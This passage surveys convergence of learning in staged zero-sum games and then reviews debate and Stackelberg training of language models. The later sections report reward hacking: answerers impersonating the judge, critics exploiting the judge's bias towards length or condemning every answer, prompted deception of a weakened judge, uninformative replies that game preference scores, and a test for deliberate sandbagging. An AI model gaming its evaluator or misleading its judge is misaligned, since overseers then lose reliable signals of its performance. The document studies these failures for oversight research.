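If both players are to learn at the same speed, something else has to steady the payoffs. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, use a slowly changing value estimate V for each state. At step t, each state does the following:

1. It forms a payoff matrix Qₜ from the immediate payoffs plus γ times the average of Vₜ₋₁ at the next state.
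2. Both players take an optimistic gradient step on this matrix.
3. The value estimate moves a fraction αₜ of the way to the payoff of current play: Vₜ = (1 − αₜ)Vₜ₋₁ + αₜ(xₜᵀQₜyₜ).

Optimistic steps work especially well with values that change slowly. An optimistic player assumes that its next gradient will resemble its last one, but a changing payoff matrix makes this prediction wrong even if the opponent's strategy stays fixed. A smaller αₜ reduces this error.

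Wei and colleagues use αₜ = (c + 1)/(c + t) with c = 2/(1 − γ). Late in a run, the estimate is mostly an average over the last 1/(c + 1) of the run, or about 0.5% for γ = 0.99. This window grows with t, so a cycle of any fixed length eventually averages out and early mistakes drop out of the average.

With exact gradients, the duality gap averaged over T steps falls as √(log T/T), up to factors that depend on the game. The squared distance of the last iterate from equilibrium falls as 1/T, but its bound includes a factor of C⁻⁴, where C is the smallest ratio of duality gap to distance from equilibrium. This factor makes the bound 10,000 times larger for a game with C = 0.1 than for one with C = 1. For 100 states and γ = 0.99, the permitted step size is at most 10⁻¹⁰.

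Wei and colleagues note that games with a last stage allow a layer-by-layer proof. The last stage converges on its own, the stage before it then faces an almost fixed game, and so on. A discounted game can return to the same state, so its errors travel in loops. The proof has to use the discount factor γ to show that the errors shrink on each pass, and slowly updated values matter most in this case.

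### Adding entropy

Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, keep the slow values but add an entropy bonus of strength τ. The maximiser's new probability for each action is proportional to

(old probability)^(1−ητ) × exp(η × the action's payoff),

and the minimiser uses the same rule with a minus sign in front of η. The exponent 1 − ητ pulls the probabilities towards uniform. The players also use this formula to predict each other's next policy, which makes the updates optimistic.

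The values now move at the constant rate α = ητ instead of an ever slower one. For a game with H stages and η up to 1/(8H), the error in the payoff matrices of stage h after t steps is at most

(1 − ητ)^(t − T_h) t^(H−h), with T_h about (H − h)(log H)/(ητ),

once t is at least T_h. With ten stages, η = 1/80 and τ = 0.01, the bound for the last stage starts to fall at once. The bound for the first stage applies only after about 166,000 steps and drops below 1 after about 1.2 million.

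Reaching an ε-accurate equilibrium of the original game takes on the order of H³/ε steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of stages. Doubling the number of stages therefore multiplies the number of steps by about eight. Both players move at the same speed, and the last iterate converges. But the value update includes both players' entropies, so each player has to share its own with the other.

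### How a proof carries error back one stage

The multi-player result of Ma and colleagues uses nearly the same algorithm, and its proof shows how an early stage can converge while a later one is still learning. It follows two quantities at each stage: dₕ(t), the largest error in the payoffs, and Lₕ(t), the distance of the strategies from the equilibrium of the game with the bonus. With N players, and ignoring the difference between current and predicted strategies, they satisfy

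Lₕ(t + 1) ≤ (1 − ητ)Lₕ(t) + 2ηN(dₕ(t) + 2dₕ(t + 1))

dₕ(t) ≤ H(1 − ητ)^t + ητ Σₖ(1 − ητ)^k [dₕ₊₁(t − k) + 2NH Lₕ₊₁(t − k)],

where k runs from 0 to t − 1. According to the first inequality, wrong payoffs push strategies away from equilibrium, but the bonus removes a share ητ of the distance at every step. The second comes from the slow update, which makes the payoffs at stage h a weighted average of what stage h + 1 was worth in the past.

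The players know the last stage's payoffs, so d_H is zero and L_H shrinks like (1 − ητ)^t. Substituting this into the second inequality for stage H − 1 gives a sum of t terms, each containing (1 − ητ)^k(1 − ητ)^(t−k) = (1 − ητ)^t, so the payoff error at that stage is of order t(1 − ητ)^t. Substituting that into the first inequality again adds up about t terms, so the strategy error is of order t²(1 − ητ)^t.

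Each earlier stage therefore adds two powers of t, which explains the 2(H − h) in the exponent of Ma and colleagues' bound. The exponential factor stays the same at every stage because past values and past strategies lose their influence at the same rate. If the values moved more slowly than ητ, their rate would determine how fast the errors at every earlier stage fall.

### Comparing the costs

Cen and colleagues compare several methods for discounted games. The last column of the table gives the size of each bound, without constants and logarithms, for S = 100 states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01.

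| Method | Who converges | Number of steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested value iteration | both players, last iterate | (1 − γ)⁻³ε⁻¹ | 10⁸ |
| Policy gradients at unequal speeds | slow player, on average | polynomial | |
| Optimistic steps with averaged values | both players, on average | S³(1 − γ)⁻⁹ε⁻² | 10²⁸ |
| Entropy-regularised steps | both players, last iterate | S(1 − γ)⁻⁵ε⁻¹ | 10¹⁴ |

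The nested method has by far the smallest bound. Single loops are easier to implement because they don't require choosing how accurately to solve each matrix game or when to start the next round, but these theorems don't show that they are faster. The gap between the bounds may partly come from the proofs rather than the methods' actual speeds. Cen and colleagues' step size for the discounted game must be below (1 − γ)³/(32,000S), or about 3 × 10⁻¹³ here, and they suggest that the factor S may be avoidable in many games.

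The entropy method needs many steps partly because its bonus introduces bias. With ten stages, two actions per player and a target of 0.01, τ must be at most about 0.00036. At η = 1/80, the values then average over roughly 220,000 steps.

A designer could also make each stage learn ten times more slowly than the next. These factors multiply, so the first of ten stages would learn a billion times more slowly than the last. With slow values, the delays of the stages add rather than multiply.

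### Goals without continuation values

Some goals have no continuation values. If a player wants to visit all rooms of a building equally often, for example, entering a room is worth more when the player seldom goes there at other times, so no fixed number can describe what the rest of the game is worth. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) studies games of this kind, in which payoffs depend on how often each player takes each action in each state. With the opponent's policy held fixed, the payoff is convex in the minimiser's frequencies and concave in the maximiser's. Ordinary Markov games are the special case where it is linear in each player's frequencies.

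Backward induction is impossible here, but the game has hidden convexity, meaning that it is nonconvex in the policies but convex in the frequencies, and a player can recover its policy from its frequencies. Kalogiannis and colleagues subtract (μ/2) times the squared length of the maximiser's frequency vector from the payoff. The payoff then satisfies a constrained version of the PL condition in the maximiser's policy, and the maximiser's best response changes at most in proportion to changes in the minimiser's policy. A slow minimiser can therefore descend Φ, much as in the two-timescale theorem.

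The nested method reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium in on the order of ε^(−5.5) iterations, and the alternating method in on the order of ε^(−6). Both bounds also include factors polynomial in the size of the game. Both methods select the best iterate of the run. In the nested method, the minimiser leaves the penalty out of its gradient because the penalty depends on the maximiser's private policy. This omission causes an error of order μ, which is acceptable because μ is of order ε.

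In experiments on repeated rock-paper-scissors with an extra useless action, a larger μ made the players learn faster but stop further from equilibrium. Both players used a step size of 0.1, so the experiments don't test the unequal learning speeds in the theorem.

### Anticipating how later players respond

The methods so far give early players a better estimate of the value of later play. If actions are continuous, early players can also correct their gradients for later players' responses. In differential backward induction, Li and colleagues arrange the players in a tree whose root moves first. Each iteration starts at the leaves, which take ordinary gradient steps. A player one level up then computes the derivatives of its children's responses, takes a corrected step, and passes the derivatives to its parent, which multiplies them by the derivatives it computes itself.

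With two levels and a single payoff f(x, y), the response derivative is −f_yx/f_yy, where subscripts denote partial derivatives. In the game −x²/2 + xy − y²/4 it is 2, and the corrected slope in x is

(y − x) + 2(x − y/2) = x,

which is the slope of Φ for every y. Plain GDA needs a maximiser more than twice as fast as the minimiser in this game, but the corrected flow converges at any ratio of speeds.

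The correction is exact here because f is quadratic. For the quartic f(x, y) = xy − y²/2 − y⁴/4 at x = 2, the best response is y = 1 and Φ has slope 1. Before y reaches 1, the two slopes are as follows.

| y | Plain slope | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00007 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.007 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

Near the best response, the error of the corrected slope is proportional to the square of the tracking error, so reducing the tracking error tenfold reduces the slope's error about a hundredfold. Far from the best response, the correction can be useless, as at y = 0, where the corrected and uncorrected slopes are both wrong by 1.

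Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, prove that in zero-sum games the only stable points of the corrected flow are local solutions for the player who moves first. If the second player takes gradient steps instead of responding perfectly, their analysis still requires the first player to be slower, with the ratio of the first player's step size to the second's going to zero. Under this condition, they prove convergence in the limit and a finite-time bound for runs that start close to a solution.

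Li and colleagues' convergence theorem is also local. The run must start near a point where the updates vanish and the linearised flow contracts, and the step size must be small enough. They stress that such a point need not be a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

With three or more levels, the formula itself can be wrong. It computes a middle player's response from that player's own payoff with the leaves held fixed, but the middle player accounts for how the leaves will react. Suppose the root receives z − x²/2, the middle player xy − y²/2 − z²/2 and the leaf −(z − y)²/2. The leaf sets z = y, so the middle player's best choice is y = x/2. The true response is therefore dy/dx = ½, but the formula gives 1. As a result, the root settles at x = 1, where it receives 0, instead of x = ½, where it would receive ⅛.

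In experiments, Li and colleagues nevertheless found that players could gain little by deviating from the solutions. In a game with one government, three sectors and six organisations that invest in security, the method converged within several seconds. Best-response dynamics on a fine grid of actions took nearly two hours to find solutions of similar quality.

### Choosing the rules of a Markov game

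In the last kind of problem, the early mover is a designer who sets the rewards of a Markov game and cares about how its players end up behaving. Let w be the designer's choice, J(w, x, y) the game's payoff and F(w, x, y) the designer's loss, which counts only at the equilibrium policies. Differentiating the equilibrium directly requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives. Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, avoid this with a method called PANDA. It minimises F + λG, where G is the duality gap

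G(w, x, y) = max over y′ of J(w, x, y′) − min over x′ of J(w, x′, y).

A small example shows why this works. Let J = (x − w)²/2 − y²/2 and F = x. The equilibrium is x = w and y = 0, so the designer's true slope in w is 1. The gap is (x − w)²/2 + y²/2, and for a given w, the penalised loss is lowest at x = w − 1/λ. Its slope in w at that point is λ(w − x) = 1, which matches the true slope. The penalty lets x move off equilibrium by 1/λ in the direction the designer prefers. The slope is λ times this displacement, so an error e in x changes the slope by λe.

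The method therefore takes on the order of log λ inner steps between updates of w. Each inner step improves two approximate best responses, which are used to estimate the gap, and then improves the pair (x, y). In general, the gradient of the penalised problem still differs from the true gradient by order 1/λ, so reaching a gradient of length ε requires λ of order 1/ε. The designer then needs on the order of ε⁻² updates and ε⁻⁶ samples, up to logarithms. (Zheng and colleagues write these as ε⁻¹ and ε⁻³ because they bound the squared gradient.) Most of the samples go into batches of size order ε⁻⁴, which are needed because λ also multiplies the sampling noise.

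The game needs an entropy bonus or a similar term to make its equilibrium unique. The theorem also assumes that the penalised loss satisfies the PL condition in the players' parameters with the same constant for every large λ. Zheng and colleagues prove such a condition for the gap alone, but their constant depends on the square of the smallest action probability. For five equally likely starting states, γ = 0.99, τ = 0.01 and a smallest probability of 1%, their formula gives a constant of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The rates omit this constant, and the theorem's step sizes depend on constants of this kind.

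In experiments, the method worked with a modest penalty. On random games with five states, λ = 1 left the players far from equilibrium, while λ = 4 brought the gap close to zero. λ = 10 did the same but slightly reduced the designer's reward. In a second test, a sentinel had to catch an intruder on a grid, and the designer wanted to keep the sentinel out of restricted cells. On both 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 grids, PANDA led to fewer visits to those cells than three earlier methods did with the same number of sampled games.

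## Evidence from training language models against each other

Debate training is a staged zero-sum game whose players are language models. One model answers a question, another criticises the answer, and a judge (a person or a third model) reads both and decides whether the answer is correct. The verdict sets both rewards, and the answerer loses whatever the critic gains. Let x be the answerer's parameters, y the critic's, and f(x, y) the critic's average reward. The answerer minimises f, and Φ(x) is the average reward of the best possible critic. Since the critic is a neural network, f is generally not concave in y, so the convergence theorems do not directly apply.

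In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In their version, two agents each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. Irving and colleagues prove that with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Training may not find optimal play, but they hope that gradient descent in self-play finds approximate equilibria and is stable near them. They also describe a possible failure in which the agents learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again.

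The safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) depends on training having converged. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The first of its four key claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. The second, that the agent is rarely wrong, applies only at such an equilibrium.

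There is little evidence for the first claim. Buhl and colleagues point out that algorithms can solve small sequential games in polynomial time when the strategies fit in a table, but debate between language models is not such a game. They have no good evidence that gradient descent avoids poor local solutions. They would infer local convergence partly from diminishing returns to training, but a player's reward can also level off while both players keep changing. For example, when the players circle the origin on f = xy, the average payoff over each full circle is zero, whatever its radius.

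### Debate with a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) describes debate training on competition mathematics at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model acts as the judge, and reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

The trained model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never changed. On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the validation problems. The trained model started slightly below that and soon passed it. It played both answerer and critic under different prompts, so the two roles shared one set of weights. The judge voted eight times on each answer. The answerer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The true answers were used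 only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

Without a critic, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of the answers contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's verdicts also became less and less correlated with the truth. With a critic, this correlation lasted much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

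Peak validation accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than debate's two-point lead over training without a critic, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

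These figures come from four debate runs with different settings, three runs without a critic, and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but concede that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

They also cut the learning rate fourfold in the debate runs to keep them stable, and trained the answerer on only half of each batch. Slower learning could therefore explain part of the delay in reward hacking. A run without a critic at the lower rate would show how much. The cut didn't change the critic's speed relative to the answerer's, so it doesn't test whether a faster critic would have helped.

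The critic also needed a length limit. In preliminary runs without one, its criticisms grew longer and it soon won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed in those runs. They attribute the critic's advantage to moving second, which lets it adapt its criticism to the answer. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, but a short criticism may not have enough words to explain a subtle error.

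### How a misled judge can still reward correct answers

Suppose the judge accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, after reading the criticism. An answerer that is right a fraction q of the time earns on average

qa + (1 − q)b = b + q(a − b).

If a and b stay fixed, the reward for becoming more accurate depends only on the difference a − b. A critic that wins nearly every debate pushes both probabilities towards zero, so a − b also approaches zero and the answerer gains almost nothing by being right. Without a critic, the answerer can earn more by raising b, as it did when it learned to impersonate the judge.

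A critic can also lower a and b by similar amounts. If a falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and b from 0.5 to 0.1, and 80% of the answers are correct, the judge's accuracy drops from 82% to 58%. But a − b is still 0.4, so the answerer's incentive to be right is unchanged.

A smaller 2026 study, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, found a similar pattern. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a standard set of math problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The answerer's accuracy still kept rising, so the error in a late stage didn't stall the first stage.

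The evidence is limited because the main comparison used one random seed. Kenton and colleagues say the model could already solve most of the problems, and they suspect the experimenters restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to reason within that limit.

Kenton and colleagues saw a similar result when they prompted both players to mislead a weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted its claims. The answerer soon stopped following its prompt to give wrong answers, and its peak accuracy was about the same as in debate without the misleading prompts.

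They weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, adding a third turn, in which the answerer replied to the criticism, improved both the judge's verdicts and the accuracy of the first answers. The extra stage thus improved the signal for the first one, and accuracy nearly reached the level of two-turn debate with the normal judge. In its replies, the answerer resorted to capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. The third turn also shifted the balance of training towards the answerer, which was now trained on two of the three turns.

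### Prover-estimator debate

A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the flaw, even when both sides know there is one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol to prevent this. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues there until the judge can check the claim directly. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and the prover can't show that any one of them is too low.

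Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Their solution concept is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The prover must commit first because they construct the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which requires a fixed prover.

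In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on this game using questions about long passages. Both players started from a Llama model with one billion parameters but had separate weights. In each iteration, the estimator learned to predict whether subclaims were true, using labels from a stronger model. The prover trained with reinforcement learning only every fifth iteration, so it had about 20 rounds of updates in a run of 100 iterations.

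Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger models with three and eight billion parameters did not clearly learn either, although the eight-billion run took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the subclaims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to one half.

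Guan and Hou conclude that gradient methods can't learn the equilibria that the incentives should produce in theory, but their data support a narrower conclusion. The prover's policy hardly moved from its starting point, so the estimator faced a nearly fixed prediction problem and still failed to improve. This suggests that the failure came from weak models, noisy labels or too little training rather than from a difficulty with equilibria. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and poor subclaims among the limitations. The estimator also minimised its prediction error instead of the prover's reward, so the training was not GDA on a zero-sum game.

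### Judge errors or cycling

The failures in the mathematics runs look like lasting bias from the judge's errors, not the oscillation that arises in bilinear games. The answerer exploited the judge even when it had no opponent to oscillate with. When there was a critic, its misleading tactics persisted or grew.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the answerer so that the critic no longer trained against a changing opponent, and rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, but the same model learned to classify the answers reasonably well when rewarded for doing that instead. The difficulty therefore lay in persuading the judge, whose verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change.

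They also looked for cycling in one debate run by matching each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Such a test would clearly detect cycling on f = xy. When the players move around a circle of radius r, a player who is an angle d further round gains (r²/2) sin d on average against the opponent's earlier version, so later versions keep beating earlier opponents for as long as the circling continues.

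In the actual run, later answerers did better against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a fixed answerer until about 25%. After that there was no consistent pattern. The versions were 5% of the run apart. If one full cycle took the whole run, versions that far apart would be separated by 18 degrees, and the later player would have 31% of the largest possible advantage. The test could therefore have detected a slow cycle, but could have missed one much shorter than 5% of the run.

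The order of play makes cycling less likely. In matching pennies, neither player sees the other's coin, so the best choice depends on the opponent's habits. A critic sees the answer before replying, so its best reply doesn't depend on how often the answerer gives that answer. But a network of limited size can't learn a separate reply to every answer. Irving and colleagues note that limited capacity can make such a game behave as if the players couldn't see each other's moves. The forgetting they worry about could then occur, especially with shared weights.

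None of these debate runs isolates the effect of the step-size ratio. To test it, experimenters could give the players separate weights and fix the answerer's learning rate. They would then set the critic's rate to 1, 3, 10 and 30 times that value, with several random seeds for each. At intervals they would freeze a copy of the answerer and train a critic against it until the critic's reward stopped rising. The final reward estimates Φ(x), and the difference between it and the current critic's reward measures how far the current critic lags behind. Buhl and colleagues propose a similar test to detect an answerer that deliberately avoids some strategies in training.

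A faster critic should reduce the lag and steady the accuracy if the critic's slowness is the problem. If the judge is the problem, accuracy could fall even as the lag shrinks, because a faster critic may find the judge's weaknesses sooner. Repeating the runs with an error-free judge would help separate the two effects. For instance, the answerer could write out a long calculation, the critic could name one line, and a program could check it. Any remaining instability would have to come from the learning itself.

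### Stackelberg preference learning

One method for language models uses two-timescale GDA by design, though for a different game. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (December 2025), Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause proposed training a Leader that answers a prompt and a Follower that sees the answer and tries to write a better one. A preference model estimates the probability that people prefer one text to the other. The Follower is trained to raise the probability that people prefer its text, and the Leader is trained to lower it. Each player is also penalized for moving away from its starting model.

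The method is meant for preferences that form cycles. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If both players choose at the same time, in equilibrium each chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A Leader who moves first always chooses A, because A loses to its best reply 60% of the time, compared with 65% for B and 75% for C.

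When every possible answer has its own entry, the payoff is concave in the Leader's probabilities and convex in the Follower's, so averages of the iterates converge, though the last iterate isn't guaranteed to. The main theoretical reason for a faster second player also doesn't apply here, because the Follower's best reply to an answer doesn't depend on the Leader's policy. An untrained Follower can make an answer look better to the Leader than it is, but never worse, so the Leader has no reason to abandon the best answer permanently, unlike the minimiser who never entered a worthwhile subgame.

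These properties may not hold for neural networks. Pásztor and colleagues use one network for both players and instruct it to improve the previous answer when it acts as the Follower. They implement the ratio of speeds as a weight r on the Follower's part of a single loss.

They compared the method with RLOO, which optimises a single reward score, and Nash-MD-PG, which seeks the equilibrium of the simultaneous game. All three started from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The preference model combined five scores, such as correctness and brevity, and its preferences formed cycles among sample answers for 57% of the prompts. Judged by this preference model, with r = 5, the Leader's answers beat the starting model's 73% of the time and RLOO's 61% of the time, and tied with Nash-MD-PG's. The Follower's revisions beat the starting model's answers 80% of the time, Nash-MD-PG's 59%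 and the Leader's 60.5%.

The method also worked on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that approximates human preferences, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. But on a second benchmark, which measures how well models follow explicit instructions, the Follower scored 61.9%, compared with 67.5% for the starting model.

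Pásztor and colleagues also varied r. The table lists how often the preference model favoured each player's answers to validation prompts over the starting model's.

| Model size | r | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1 | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| 0.5 billion | 5 | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| 0.5 billion | 10 | 71.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 1 | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 3 | 77.1% | 80.3% |
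| 1.5 billion | 5 | 72.0% | 81.8% |

On the smaller model, raising r to 5 improved the Follower's result by about two points and worsened the Leader's by about four, while r = 10 was worse for both. Because the players share weights, a larger r also reduces the Leader's share of each update, and the optimiser rescales the combined gradient, so these results don't show that a faster second player stabilises training.

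The larger model's high scores at r = 1 are misleading too. It had learned to answer every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details, which scored well on brevity and simplicity.
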